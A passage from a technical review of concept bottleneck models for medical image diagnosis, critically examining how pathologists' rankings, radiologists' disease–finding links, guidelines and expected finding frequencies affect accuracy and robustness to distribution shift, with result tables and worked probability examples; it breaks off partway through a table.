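The ranking improved all 12 scores, by an average of 3.0 points on SciRep and 4.8 on RaabinWBC. These gains are small compared with the drop in scores caused by the shift, since every model scored above 99% on new images from Barcelona. The consistency of the gains supports the method, but no single comparison is convincing, because the intervals overlap in all 12, although overlap does not rule out a real difference.

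The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which may be large for RaabinWBC. *Benchmarking White Blood Cell Classification Under Domain Shift* (2023) lists a RaabinWBC test set of the same size in which the largest class has 2,660 images and the smallest has 89, though each class counts for a fifth of the macro F1.

The main risk of a new stain is that the model will fail to recognise findings, and an importance ranking doesn't train it to recognise purple granules under another stain. The ranking can help by making the model rely less on findings that the new stain distorts, but only if the pathologist happened to rate those findings Low. She rated cytoplasm colour Low for three cell types and High for the other two. Tsutsui and colleagues later found that their model sometimes misidentified cytoplasm colour when the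 staining differed.

The gap between laboratories remained in the group's later work. In 2026, Tsutsui and colleagues used the Barcelona images to train a different model, which first divides the cell into parts such as nucleus and cytoplasm. It scored 74.20% on SciRep and 56.44% on RaabinWBC, within the range of the CBMs above.

### Rankings at random

The extra loss, like KnoBo's parameter prior, might help regardless of its medical content. To test this, Pang and colleagues replaced the pathologist's ranking with a random one in the VGG16 model with 128 hidden units.

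| Test set | No ranking | Random ranking | Pathologist's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciRep | 66.31 ± 3.73 | 67.36 ± 0.30 | 70.50 ± 2.94 |
| RaabinWBC | 54.45 ± 3.14 | 52.68 ± 3.92 | 58.40 ± 5.55 |

The random ranking produced a quarter of the gain on SciRep and a small loss on RaabinWBC. This is better evidence that the content of medical knowledge matters than anything in the KnoBo experiments, but it is still weak. The intervals for random and expert rankings overlap on both test sets, and the random ranking was tested on only one of the six models, the one with the largest gain on SciRep. Pang and colleagues don't report how many random rankings they tried, or whether these had the same number of High and Low ratings as the pathologist's.

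A random ranking can also do harm, for example by making the model ignore granule colour in eosinophils. Outperforming it shows that a sensible ranking is better than an arbitrary one, but researchers could compute a sensible ranking without a pathologist, from the correlations between concepts and cell types in the training data. If that ranking worked as well, the benefit would come from concentrating on the strongest findings and would not require outside knowledge.

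### The weight of the alignment loss

The results depend heavily on $\lambda$, the weight of the alignment losses. In the supplement, Pang and colleagues report F1 for six values of $\lambda$ in the same VGG16 model.

| Weight | Barcelona | SciRep | RaabinWBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary CBM) | 99.78 ± 0.04 | 66.31 ± 3.73 | 54.45 ± 3.14 |
| 0.3 | 99.70 ± 0.06 | 60.68 ± 0.67 | 55.52 ± 3.93 |
| 0.6 | 99.63 ± 0.14 | 64.55 ± 3.97 | 57.22 ± 7.54 |
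| 1 | 99.67 ± 0.06 | 70.50 ± 2.94 | 58.40 ± 8.54 |
| 3 | 99.61 ± 0.21 | 71.54 ± 3.49 | 52.64 ± 5.32 |
| 5 | 99.01 ± 0.58 | 68.60 ± 8.52 | 33.97 ± 3.46 |

Only a weight of 1 beats the ordinary CBM on both outside test sets. At 0.3, SciRep falls almost six points below the ordinary CBM, and at 5, RaabinWBC falls by 20. One would expect the drop at 5 if the loss had made the model depend on every High concept and the new stain had spoiled one of them, but Pang and colleagues did not test that explanation. At a weight of 1, the RaabinWBC average is the same here as in the main results, but the interval is wider (±8.54 against ±5.55), and the paper doesn't explain why.

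Pang and colleagues do not say how they chose the weight of the alignment loss. They used 1 for five of the six blood-cell models and 3 for the sixth, and values from 1 to 5 for skin disease. They could hardly have chosen it using the images from Barcelona, because F1 there barely changes with the weight and is highest with no alignment loss.

If the researchers chose weights by their scores on the outside test sets, the gains are overstated. Even if the alignment loss did nothing and a model's six scores differed only by chance, the best of the five nonzero weights would beat the ordinary CBM five times out of six. Chance would less often produce a gain on both blood-cell test sets with the same weight, so selection probably can't explain the whole pattern. But a hospital would also have to choose a weight, and would need labelled images from its own equipment to do so. It could instead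 use a few such images to adjust the concepts, as He and colleagues did in 2025.

### Skin disease

Pang and colleagues trained models to separate benign from malignant skin conditions, using 910 images from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs. They used 22 concepts that dermatologists had labelled, such as "ulcer" and "plaque". They also tested the models on an outside dataset, the 656 images of Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI).

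| Model | DDI, ordinary CBM | DDI, with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, linear | 58.87 ± 0.39 | 60.13 ± 0.85 |
| VGG16, 20 units | 52.33 ± 6.01 | 54.78 ± 7.10 |
| VGG16, 128 units | 51.60 ± 7.28 | 56.01 ± 1.06 |
| ViT-B/16, linear | 57.78 ± 2.54 | 59.46 ± 1.58 |
| ViT-B/16, 20 units | 53.44 ± 3.44 | 57.11 ± 4.97 |
| ViT-B/16, 128 units | 55.88 ± 3.52 | 59.04 ± 3.72 |

All six models improved, by an average of 2.8 points, and the intervals for the first model narrowly miss overlapping. Performance is poor throughout, given that random guessing on two classes already gives a macro F1 close to 50%. On other Fitzpatrick images, F1 changed by between −0.3 and +1.4 points.

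Pang and colleagues took the "clinical knowledge" in this experiment from the discussion in *SkinCon* (2023), the paper that introduced the concept labels, not from a clinician's ranking. That discussion interprets the weights one model had learned and the errors another model made on DDI. Some of the knowledge may therefore have come from training data, and some from the images later used for testing.

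Rating concepts separately for each class is also redundant when there are only two classes. The probabilities of "benign" and "malignant" add up to 1, so removing a concept changes both by the same amount, and every concept is equally important to both.

An outside group, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), has since tested the method on the same shift as a comparison for their own model in *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*. With a different image network, the ranking raised F1 on DDI from 57.49% to 59.66%, a gain close to the original ones. F1 for the concepts fell from 53.09% to 51.47%, so better concept recognition does not explain the improvement. Pang and colleagues had shown images in which the model with the ranking scored the concepts better and so corrected the diagnosis, but those examples may not be typical.

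Gao and colleagues' own model did even better, at 63.42%, without any ranking from clinicians. It rounds each concept score to "present" or "absent" and learns rules that combine concepts with "and" and "or". Rounding alone did not help, since a CBM with rounded scores and no rules reached only 56.96%. On this test, restricting the form of the label predictor helped more than using clinicians' knowledge of which findings matter.

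### The reviewers' objections

The MICCAI conference accepted the paper and published its reviews. Two reviewers gave it a weak accept. The third recommended rejection and asked for more experiments, especially on a large dataset with many concepts, such as chest X-rays. This reviewer also objected that Pang and colleagues had compared their method only with the original CBM, and asked for comparisons with newer CBMs and with a 2023 method for transferring interpretable models to new hospitals. Pang and colleagues replied that the conference's rules barred new experiments at that stage and that their loss could be added to any CBM. They considered the comparison with the 2023 method unfair because that method needs some labelled images from the new hospital. This distinction is reasonable if they did not use such images to choose $\lambda$.

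Another reviewer asked why they had not constrained the label predictor's weights instead. They answered that removing concepts also works for nonlinear label predictors, and that constraints on weights depend on thresholds that are hard to justify and need extensive tuning. The results for different values of $\lambda$ show that their method needs careful tuning too.

The reviewer who recommended rejection noted that chest X-rays can involve more than 50 concepts and thought that removing each one in turn could become difficult. Pang and colleagues replied that removing one concept at a time takes far less computation than calculating Shapley values, a standard measure that averages a concept's effect over all combinations of the others. They cited their results with 11 and 22 concepts as a sign that larger sets would work.

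The measure takes little computation, because each removal only requires running the small label predictor again. The clinician's work grows faster, since a list of 150 concepts, as in KnoBo, would need 750 ratings for five diagnoses. Long lists also tend to contain near-duplicates, like KnoBo's two questions about ground-glass opacity. Removing either one may barely change the diagnosis while the other remains, so both would score as unimportant even if the model relied on little else.

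## Radiologists' maps from diseases to findings

Pang and colleagues asked a pathologist how much each finding matters for recognising a type of cell. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan instead asked a radiologist which findings each disease tends to produce, and used the answers to build a chest X-ray CBM called XpertCausal. Its label predictor calculates how likely each combination of diseases would be to produce the observed findings, then applies Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings. The frequency of each disease is a separate input, so a new hospital could in principle substitute its own. However, the researchers tested XpertCausal on only one dataset, with no distribution shift.

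### One radiologist's table

The radiologist rated every pairing of 11 findings with six labels as a strong link, a weak link or no link.

| Finding | Strong link | Weak links |
|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable | No relevant finding | none |
| Mass | Suspicious malignancy | Pleural effusion |
| Nodular disease | Suspicious malignancy | Pneumonia |
| Irregular hilum or mediastinum | Suspicious malignancy | Cardiac failure |
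| Pneumonitis | Pneumonia | none |
| Consolidation | Pneumonia | none |
| Infection | Pneumonia | none |
| Opacities | none | Malignancy, pneumonia, cardiac failure |
| Pleural disease | Pleural effusion | Malignancy, pneumonia, cardiac failure, pneumothorax |
| Enlarged heart | Cardiac failure | none |
| Absent lung markings | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |

That makes 10 strong links, 11 weak links and 45 pairs with no link. The pairs with no link, two-thirds of the total, mark a finding as irrelevant to a disease, which KnoBo's table of signs could not do.

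Some of the findings are close to diagnoses themselves. Pneumonitis means inflammation of the lung, which is nearly the same as pneumonia, and "infection" is a conclusion a radiologist draws from an image. The only finding without a strong link is opacities, the vaguest on the list.

### How a disease produces a finding

XpertCausal uses a formula called noisy-OR. Each disease that is present has its own chance of producing a finding, and the finding is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it. For finding $k$ and a set of diseases $y$,

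$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk}).$$

Here $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link from disease $j$ to finding $k$. The "leak" $\lambda_k$ is the chance that the finding appears for some reason outside the model. The radiologist's ratings set the starting strengths, and training adjusts them, except that any link the radiologist ruled out stays at zero.

The idea is much older than CBMs. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011) describes QMR-DT, a diagnostic network from around 1990 that also combined noisy-OR links with a leak. It had 40,740 links between 534 diseases and 4,040 findings, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013), so fewer than 2% of the possible disease-finding pairs were linked. A doctor had to supply the findings, whereas XpertCausal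 gets them from an image network.

In an invented example, a finding has a leak of 0.1 and a disease's link to it has strength 0.5. The finding appears in 10% of patients without the disease, and its probability rises to $1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ in patients with the disease.

A noisy-OR link can only make a finding more likely, but any disease should make "unremarkable" less likely. The radiologist's table deals with this by linking "unremarkable" only to the label "no relevant finding".

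### From findings back to diseases

To diagnose a patient, XpertCausal compares all possible combinations of diseases:

$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(c \mid y')\,P(y')}.$$

Six labels allow at most 64 combinations, so a computer can check every one. Rafferty and colleagues estimated $P(y)$, how often each combination occurs, from the training data.

Suppose 20% of patients have the disease in the invented example. The probability of disease in a patient with the finding is then

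$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.20}{0.55 \times 0.20 + 0.10 \times 0.80} \approx 58\%.$$

If only 5% of patients at the new hospital have the disease, and the link and the leak are unchanged, the same finding gives a probability of about 22%. A model that kept the old disease frequency would still give 58%, more than twice the correct figure.

The formula also lets one disease explain a finding that would otherwise be stronger evidence of another. Suppose a second disease has a link of 0.6 to the same finding, and the patient is known to have it. The finding is then likely whether or not the first disease is present. If the first disease has a frequency of 20%, its probability given the finding is 24% instead of 58%. A finding can therefore change the probability of a disease to which it has no link. For example, an enlarged heart makes cardiac failure more likely, and because cardiac failure can explain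 opacities, the opacities are then weaker evidence of pneumonia.

### Moving the model to another hospital

Models without noisy-OR can also be updated for a new disease frequency. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that Bayes' rule can correct any model's predicted probabilities for such a change, just as a new intercept corrects a logistic label predictor. The correction requires accurate probabilities to begin with, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends calibrating a classifier before adapting it.

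Noisy-OR has a clearer advantage when several diseases share findings. Suppose an outbreak gives the second disease to half of patients, independently of the first, which stays at 20%. A patient with the finding now has a 32% chance of having the first disease, down from 58% when the second was absent. A separate classifier for the first disease would not reflect this drop if the hospital corrected only for that disease's own frequency, which has not changed. XpertCausal would account for it once someone entered the new frequencies.

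The hospital still has to find those frequencies. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) suggests taking them from medical records or epidemiological research, or estimating them from the new data. Its method assumes that each disease looks the same as before and that the equipment has not changed.

The leak may be the number in the model least likely to hold in a new setting, since it stands for every cause the six labels leave out. In a region where many people have old tuberculosis scars, nodules would be common in patients with none of the listed diseases. If the leak in the invented example rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the correct probability at a disease frequency of 5% would be 14%, but the model would still give 22% if only its disease frequency were updated. Weaker links have a similar effect. A screening clinic sees cancers earlier than a hospital does,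 and early cancers are less likely to show as a mass.

Concept scores also depend on how common the disease is. In the example, 19% of patients have the finding when the disease is common and about 12% when it is rare. XpertCausal uses predicted probabilities for the findings rather than a yes or no. A concept predictor trained where the finding is common will tend to overestimate its probability where it is rare, and changing $P(y)$ does not correct those scores.

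### The results on MIMIC-CXR

Rafferty and colleagues used 40,083 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with 10% held out for testing. They compared XpertCausal with three other models:

- **Learned links** has the same formulas, but training can give any strength to all 66 links.
- **XpertXAI** is the team's earlier CBM, from *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025). Its label predictor is a decision tree.
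- **InceptionV3** is a convolutional network that goes straight from image to labels.

The three concept-based models share one concept predictor, also an InceptionV3 network. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of a condition and how often it occurs.

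| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Learned links | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

XpertCausal's AUROC is 11.4 points higher than the plain network's, but only 3.4 points higher than that of the model with learned links. The second comparison is the closest in the study, so the radiologist's links account for only 3.4 points of the gain. The results include no error bars or repeated training runs, but with about 4,000 test images, the 3.4-point difference is probably more than sampling noise.

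The improvement may come partly from having fewer links, not just from the radiologist's choice of links. To separate these effects, the researchers could have placed 21 links at random, much as Pang and colleagues tried a random ranking. They could also have kept only the 21 strongest learned links. The learned model already agreed fairly well with the radiologist, with average strengths of 0.58 for the links the radiologist called strong, 0.31 for the weak ones and 0.09 for the absent ones. Keeping its strongest links might therefore have recovered much of the table without a radiologist.

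The other two comparisons are less informative. A single decision tree gives few distinct scores, which tends to hurt AUROC and calibration, so XpertXAI's deficit does not show that reasoning from disease to finding is better than the reverse. On F1, it trails the learned links by only 0.4 points. A logistic label predictor would have been a fairer comparison.

The plain network, which learned the labels directly, averaged an AUROC of 0.683, which seems surprisingly low. The same type of network reached 0.84 for pleural disease, 0.87 for an enlarged heart and 0.91 for "unremarkable" when it learned the findings, and those three findings are similar to three of the six labels. The plain network may have been badly trained.

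The low calibration error was measured on a test set with the same artificial mix of diseases as the training set. Most patients in the original collection had no relevant finding, and Rafferty and colleagues discarded many of these cases before dividing the data into training and test sets. $P(y)$ therefore matches the test set but not a hospital. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes this kind of rebalancing as a common cause of frequency shift. In a ward with more healthy patients, XpertCausal would overestimate the probability of disease until someone replaced $P(y)$.

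Some test patients may also appear in the training data. The researchers kept one image per study to prevent leakage between patients, but a patient with several X-ray examinations could still have one in the training set and another in the test set.

### Findings and labels from the same reports

Both the findings and the diagnoses in this experiment come from phrase rules applied to the same radiology reports. Software removes irrelevant sections, looks for phrases a radiologist listed, and skips negated mentions such as "no effusion". In the 2025 version, the radiologist chose the phrases by reading sample reports for each disease and took about 20 minutes to list the concepts for all six labels.

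This makes the link from findings to labels stronger than it would be in medicine. If the same sentence about fluid around the lung counts as both "pleural disease" and "pleural effusion", the two will agree even if the sentence is wrong. A label predictor can then score well by reconstructing the phrase rules. All three concept-based models benefit, but the plain network does not because it never learns the findings.

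The overlap also affects the comparison between the radiologist's links and the learned ones. One radiologist designed both the concept definitions and the table of links, so the table may partly reflect how the labels were made. The 3.4-point gain could then come from knowledge of the labelling as well as of disease. Diagnoses from another source, such as biopsies for cancer or heart ultrasound for cardiac failure, would test the medical links separately from the labelling.

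Phrase rules may also explain the strangest links the unconstrained model learned. It gave pneumothorax, air trapped outside the lung, a link of 0.46 to "unremarkable". A report on such a patient can still call the heart unremarkable. A rule that searches for the word may then record that finding, in which case the link would describe the data accurately but be medically useless.

XpertXAI's F1 fell from 0.861 in the 2025 paper to 0.680 in the 2026 paper, while the plain network's fell only from 0.631 to 0.612. One possible reason is that in the 2025 version, the concept "enlarged heart" predicted the label cardiomegaly, the medical term for an enlarged heart. The 2026 version replaced that label with cardiac failure and reduced the number of concepts from 17 to 11. Other parts of the data also changed, so the drop has no single clear cause, but it shows how much a CBM's score can depend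 on the choice of labels.

Rafferty and colleagues acknowledge that 11 findings and six labels cover only part of chest radiology, and that they relied on one radiologist. They plan to test on external datasets and to have radiologists formally evaluate the explanations. Until then, the argument for XpertCausal under distribution shift is based on its formula.

### Links that a model may not use

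A list of permitted links can reduce leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces CREAM, a CBM that blocks every link except those its designer draws in a graph. One test used small pictures of ten kinds of clothing, with eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so even perfect concept scores allow only 60% accuracy. An ordinary CBM reached 91%, which is possible only if its concept scores contained information beyond what the concepts mean.

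When CREAM allowed each class to use only its own concepts, accuracy fell to 57% and the measured leakage disappeared. Restricting only the links between concepts was much less effective, with accuracy still at 90%, or 68% when the researchers also made competing concepts mutually exclusive. KnoBo has no such restriction, so each of its 150 concept scores can influence every diagnosis.

If the concept list is incomplete, blocking links lowers accuracy, perhaps by more than a developer will accept. CREAM therefore has an optional side-channel that carries image features around the concepts, which raised accuracy on the clothing images to 92%. The channel is switched off at random during training so that the model learns to rely mainly on concepts. Information about a confounder could still reach the prediction through this channel, as it apparently did through the residual path of the post-hoc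 CBM. The main experiments, on clothing, birds and faces, include no distribution shift.

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) present C²BM, a model that arranges concepts in a causal graph. An algorithm proposes links from the data, and a language model with access to retrieved documents then decides the direction of uncertain links or removes them. They tested C²BM under a data shift, using coloured digits that it had to classify as odd or even. In the training images, every odd digit was green and every even digit was red or blue. The test images reversed these colours.

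The algorithm proposed a link between colour and parity, and the language model correctly removed it. C²BM still failed on the reversed images, as did every other model, because its image encoder had learned the colour shortcut. Its accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model, only after the researchers supplied the true digit. The graph had corrected how the model related concepts to the label, but not how it recognised concepts in the image. Even 90% is low for a model that has been given the digit, since the digit determines parity.

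The remaining errors may come from another feature of C²BM. Each variable is a weighted sum of its causes in the graph, but a network computes the weights separately for each image, so information can reach the answer through the weights without appearing in the concepts. De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any function of the image, whatever the graph. When they altered every link in the graphs for five simulated datasets, accuracy stayed within two points of its level with 5% of the links altered. They present this as robustness to mistakes in the graph, but it also means that good accuracy on ordinary data is not evidence that the causal knowledge is correct.

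C²BM's one medical imaging test supports the same conclusion. It scored 80.5% at detecting pneumothorax on chest X-rays, compared with 76.6% for a linear CBM. But a concept model that has no causal graph and passes extra image information to its label predictor scored 80.1%, and an ordinary network scored 80.0%. The training and test images came from the same collection, and GPT-4o wrote the concepts.

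Documents improved one of the graphs, a network of protein signals, in which the language model left 12 wrong links without documents and seven with them. The documents included the research paper that gave the dataset its name, so the language model may have read the correct links there. Documents made no difference on a patient-monitoring network.

### Written guidelines

A guideline contains rules about combinations of findings that a table linking diseases to findings leaves out. MedCBR, by Harmanani and colleagues, uses text from BI-RADS, the standard scheme for describing and grading breast lesions, in both training and its final explanations. Before training, a vision-language model writes a report for each image, using the image, its true findings, its diagnosis and the guideline. The image network then learns to match images to these reports while learning to predict the findings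 and the diagnosis.

The guideline-based reports improved diagnosis slightly, raising AUROC from 93.6% to 94.2% on breast ultrasound and from 83.2% to 84.0% on mammograms. In a version with a true bottleneck, the gains were 0.2 and 1.3 points. Harmanani and colleagues did not compare these reports with reports written without the guideline, so some of the improvement may come from training on any descriptive text.

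Giving the guideline to the language model that writes the explanations changed its decisions more, at least on mammograms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected, rose from 61.5% to 78.7%, while specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly called benign, fell from 87.5% to 76.0%. The guideline apparently made the model more likely to call a lesion cancer. On ultrasound, sensitivity stayed at 82.5% and specificity rose by less than two points.

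These results come from cross-validation within each dataset, so they do not show whether a written guideline helps at a new hospital. The paper's "external validation" is a test on bird species, with a field guide in place of BI-RADS.

A guideline is also of limited use if the model misreads the image. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, received the images and the guideline but not MedCBR's predicted findings. A radiologist who reviewed 20 cases scored it at 99% on ultrasound and 100% on mammograms for assigning the BI-RADS grade that matched its stated findings. But it detected only 35% of the cancers on ultrasound and 45% on mammograms.

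## Expected frequencies and measuring tools for recognising concepts

A causal graph or a guideline helps little if the model identifies concepts in the image incorrectly, so researchers have also built medical knowledge into the concept predictor. Developers can give the predictor the expected frequency of each finding in each disease, which an expert can provide in far less time than it takes to annotate every image. They can also take measurements with existing software, such as a program that outlines cell nuclei.

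### Learning a finding from its frequency

In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs trained CBMs to separate malignant from benign lesions when only some patients had concept annotations. They used masses and calcifications from the mammogram collection CBIS-DDSM, and lung nodules from the CT collection LIDC-IDRI, with 1,204 to 1,545 training images for each task. A typical concept is a spiculated margin, where fine lines radiate from the edge of the lesion.

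For patients without annotations, the model has only the diagnosis $y$ and a table of expected frequencies, $\pi_{y,k} = P(c_k = 1 \mid y)$, for each finding $k$. An extra loss compares these with the average concept scores in each training batch:

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{|Y_B|}\sum_{y \in Y_B}\text{BCE}\Big(\frac{1}{|U_y|}\sum_{i \in U_y}\hat{c}_i,\ \pi_y\Big).$$

Here $Y_B$ is the set of diagnoses among the batch's unannotated patients, and $U_y$ is the group of those patients with diagnosis $y$. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which is lowest when the average score equals the expected frequency.

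The same kind of knowledge sets the starting weights of the label predictor:

$$w_k^{(0)} = \text{logit}\,P(y{=}1 \mid c_k{=}1) - \text{logit}\,P(y{=}1 \mid c_k{=}0),$$

where $\text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a worked example, *Diagnostic accuracy of digital breast tomosynthesis in combination with 2D mammography* gives counts for 258 breast masses. Of the 144 malignant masses, 89 had a spiculated margin, compared with three of the 114 benign ones. The odds of malignancy are therefore 89 to 3 with the finding and 55 to 111 without it, so the starting weight is

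$$\log\frac{89}{3} - \log\frac{55}{111} = 3.39 + 0.70 = 4.09.$$

A spiculated margin multiplies the odds of cancer by about 60. By Bayes' rule, the weight also equals $\text{logit}\,\pi_{1,k} - \text{logit}\,\pi_{0,k}$, so the two expected frequencies are enough to calculate it.

Each weight is calculated from one finding alone, so when findings tend to occur together, the evidence they share is counted twice. In the same data, an irregular shape has a weight of 3.75. A mass with both findings would have its odds multiplied by more than 2,500, although the second finding probably adds little once the first is known. Training hardly corrects this in the label predictor, whose weights moved by less than 0.5% of their overall length when there were no annotated patients.

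### Why the starting weights matter most

With annotations for 10% of patients, the standard CBM recognised concepts with an average AUROC of 0.619 for masses, 0.650 for calcifications and 0.597 for nodules. The priors raised these figures to 0.741, 0.787 and 0.642. Ma and Gilhuijs also removed the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives concept AUROC averaged over annotation levels of 0, 5, 10 and 20%.

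| Version | Masses | Calcifications | Nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.547 |
| Frequency matching, random starting weights | 0.653 | 0.671 | 0.603 |
| Prior starting weights, no frequency matching | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.619 |
| Both | 0.716 | 0.757 | 0.629 |

Frequency matching helps a model that starts from random weights, but adds at most 0.01 once the weights come from the prior. Ma and Gilhuijs suggest that the starting weights stabilise the label predictor. The gradient of the diagnosis loss offers a more specific explanation. If $z_k$ is the concept score before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, then, leaving aside the extra weight for the rarer class,

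$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{diag}}}{\partial z_k} = (\hat{y} - y)\,w_k\,\hat{c}_k(1-\hat{c}_k).$$

For a patient with cancer, $\hat{y} - y$ is negative, so training raises the score of every concept with a positive weight and lowers the rest. Random weights start with the wrong sign for about half the concepts. If "spiculated" is one of them, training on the diagnosis labels lowers its score in cancers. Weights from the prior start with the correct sign.

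The size of the prior weights may matter as well as their direction. The reported drift figures imply that the prior weights, taken together, were 10 to 20 times as large as the random ones, and larger weights send a stronger signal to the concept predictor. Ma and Gilhuijs did not test random weights of the same size or prior weights shuffled among the findings, either of which would separate the effect of size from that of direction.

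If this explanation is right, a concept score can improve by becoming a second estimate of the diagnosis. In the 258 breast masses, using the true diagnosis alone as the "spiculated" score would give an AUROC of 0.82 for spiculation. A score that predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.825, as the mass model did at 10% annotation, but contained no other information about margins would still reach about 0.71. Few findings separate the two diagnoses as well as spiculation does, so this effect probably can't explain all of the average gain. Measuring concept AUROC among the malignant lesions alone would show how much it explains, but Ma and Gilhuijs report only the overall averages.

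The frequency and diagnosis losses can't prevent this on their own. Neither would change if two unannotated cancer patients in a batch swapped all their concept scores, so nothing in training specifies which of them has the spiculated mass. *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode* (Han and Kim, 2026) makes the general point that a loss can't determine a property of the concepts if changing that property leaves the loss the same. Its CBM estimates the heart's largest and smallest volumes from ultrasound video and uses them to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood pumped out with each beat. The ejection fraction stays the same if both volumes double. Trained on the ejection fraction alone, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, but its estimated volumes had a standard deviation of 0.1 millilitres, against 36 and 46 in the real measurements. Training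 on volumes in millilitres cut the error in the larger volume from 90 to 26 millilitres. In the cancer models, this direct supervision of the concepts has to come from the annotated patients.

Better concept scores made little difference to the diagnosis of breast lesions, where the AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the standard CBM's. For nodules, the AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.773. At 10% annotation, replacing wrong nodule concepts with the radiologists' labels raised it from 0.764 to 0.903. But the "malignant" label in LIDC-IDRI comes from radiologists, who rated malignancy alongside the findings, so the two ratings should agree more closely than findings and biopsy results would.

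Ma and Gilhuijs also tested whether the vision-language models Mammo-CLIP and CT-CLIP could recognise the concepts without task-specific training. Both had concept AUROCs of around 0.50, no better than guessing. These are small specialised models, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger general models of late 2026. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5, an earlier general model, also struggled with complex questions about mammograms.

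### Counted frequencies against radiologists' rules

Ma and Gilhuijs wrote one set of expected frequencies by hand, using broad associations from BI-RADS and radiology, and calculated another from counts in the training patients. The table again averages concept AUROC over the four lowest annotation levels.

| Source of the frequencies | Masses | Calcifications | Nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard CBM) | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.547 |
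| Manual | 0.681 | 0.726 | 0.626 |
| Counted in the training patients | 0.716 | 0.757 | 0.629 |

The manual frequencies produced about three-quarters of the gain for breast lesions and nearly all of it for nodules. The comparison favours the counted frequencies. Ma and Gilhuijs calculated these from the concept labels of all the training patients, even at "0% annotation", so the counted version needed the labelling that the method is meant to avoid. They also tuned the strength of the frequency loss on the counted version and kept that setting for the manual one.

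Counted frequencies fit better because they match the collection's mix of patients and its definitions, such as how pronounced the lines must be before a margin counts as spiculated. The same fit may be a weakness at another hospital. At a screening clinic, for example, only 35% of malignant masses might be spiculated, instead of the 62% in the worked example. If the benign frequency were unchanged, the finding should multiply the odds of cancer by 20, but a model that kept the counted weight would multiply them by 60. A radiologist's rough figure could be wrong for both places, but it would be less closely tied to the peculiarities of one collection.

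Rough figures can also cause errors. If 62% of the training cancers are spiculated but the manual table gives 40%, frequency matching pushes the concept predictor to mark the finding as absent in many lesions that have it. Finding out which error does more harm in a new setting would take experiments. Ma and Gilhuijs warn that counted priors "may encode cohort-specific correlations", but they did not test an external cohort.

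In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks for Lung Nodule Malignancy*, Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) used features from two pretrained CT models to train predictors for eight findings on 2,610 annotated lung nodules from LIDC-IDRI. They then used scans from a US screening trial to fit a label predictor to these findings and the nodule's size, and tested it on 2,487 nodules from Duke University's screening programme.

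| Input to the label predictor | AUROC, same trial | AUROC, Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Eight findings and size | 0.86 for both CT models | 0.72 and 0.73 |
| Size alone | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| CT features, no concepts | not given in the text | 0.60 and 0.67 |

The bottleneck did better at Duke than the unrestricted features, but so did a simple measurement of nodule size. The concept predictors were already weak on LIDC-IDRI, where they explained at most 24% of the variation in the radiologists' ratings, and almost none for calcification and roundness. Tushar and colleagues used no expected frequencies, so their result does not show which source transfers better to new data. It does show that having concept labels for every nodule in one collection does not guarantee useful concepts in another.

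### No annotated images at all

Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, went further and trained the concept predictor without annotating any individual image. Their method, PCP, starts from a network's $M$ raw concept features, $z$. For each training image, it draws a random list of findings $\tilde{c}$ from the frequencies for that diagnosis. If 97% of melanomas have an atypical pigment network, the list for a melanoma includes one 97% of the time. The list then strengthens the features it names:

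$$z' = z \odot \big(1 + \beta\,\text{softmax}(z \odot \tilde{c})\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\beta$ sets the strength. A final layer turns $z'$ into concept probabilities $\hat{c}$. Training asks these to resemble the expected findings of the correct diagnosis more than those of any other, with the resemblance to diagnosis $k$ given by

$$s_k = \sum_m \hat{c}_m\,P(c_m \mid k).$$

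Other loss terms make the features of images with the same diagnosis more similar, match average concept scores to the expected frequencies, and reduce the number of findings the model relies on. Once trained, the model needs only the image.

Two of the four datasets had concept labels to check the result against: PH2, which has 200 skin-lesion images, and the white blood cell dataset that Pang and colleagues also used.

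| Concept F1 (%) | Blood cells | PH2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on concept labels | 88.8 | 75.4 |
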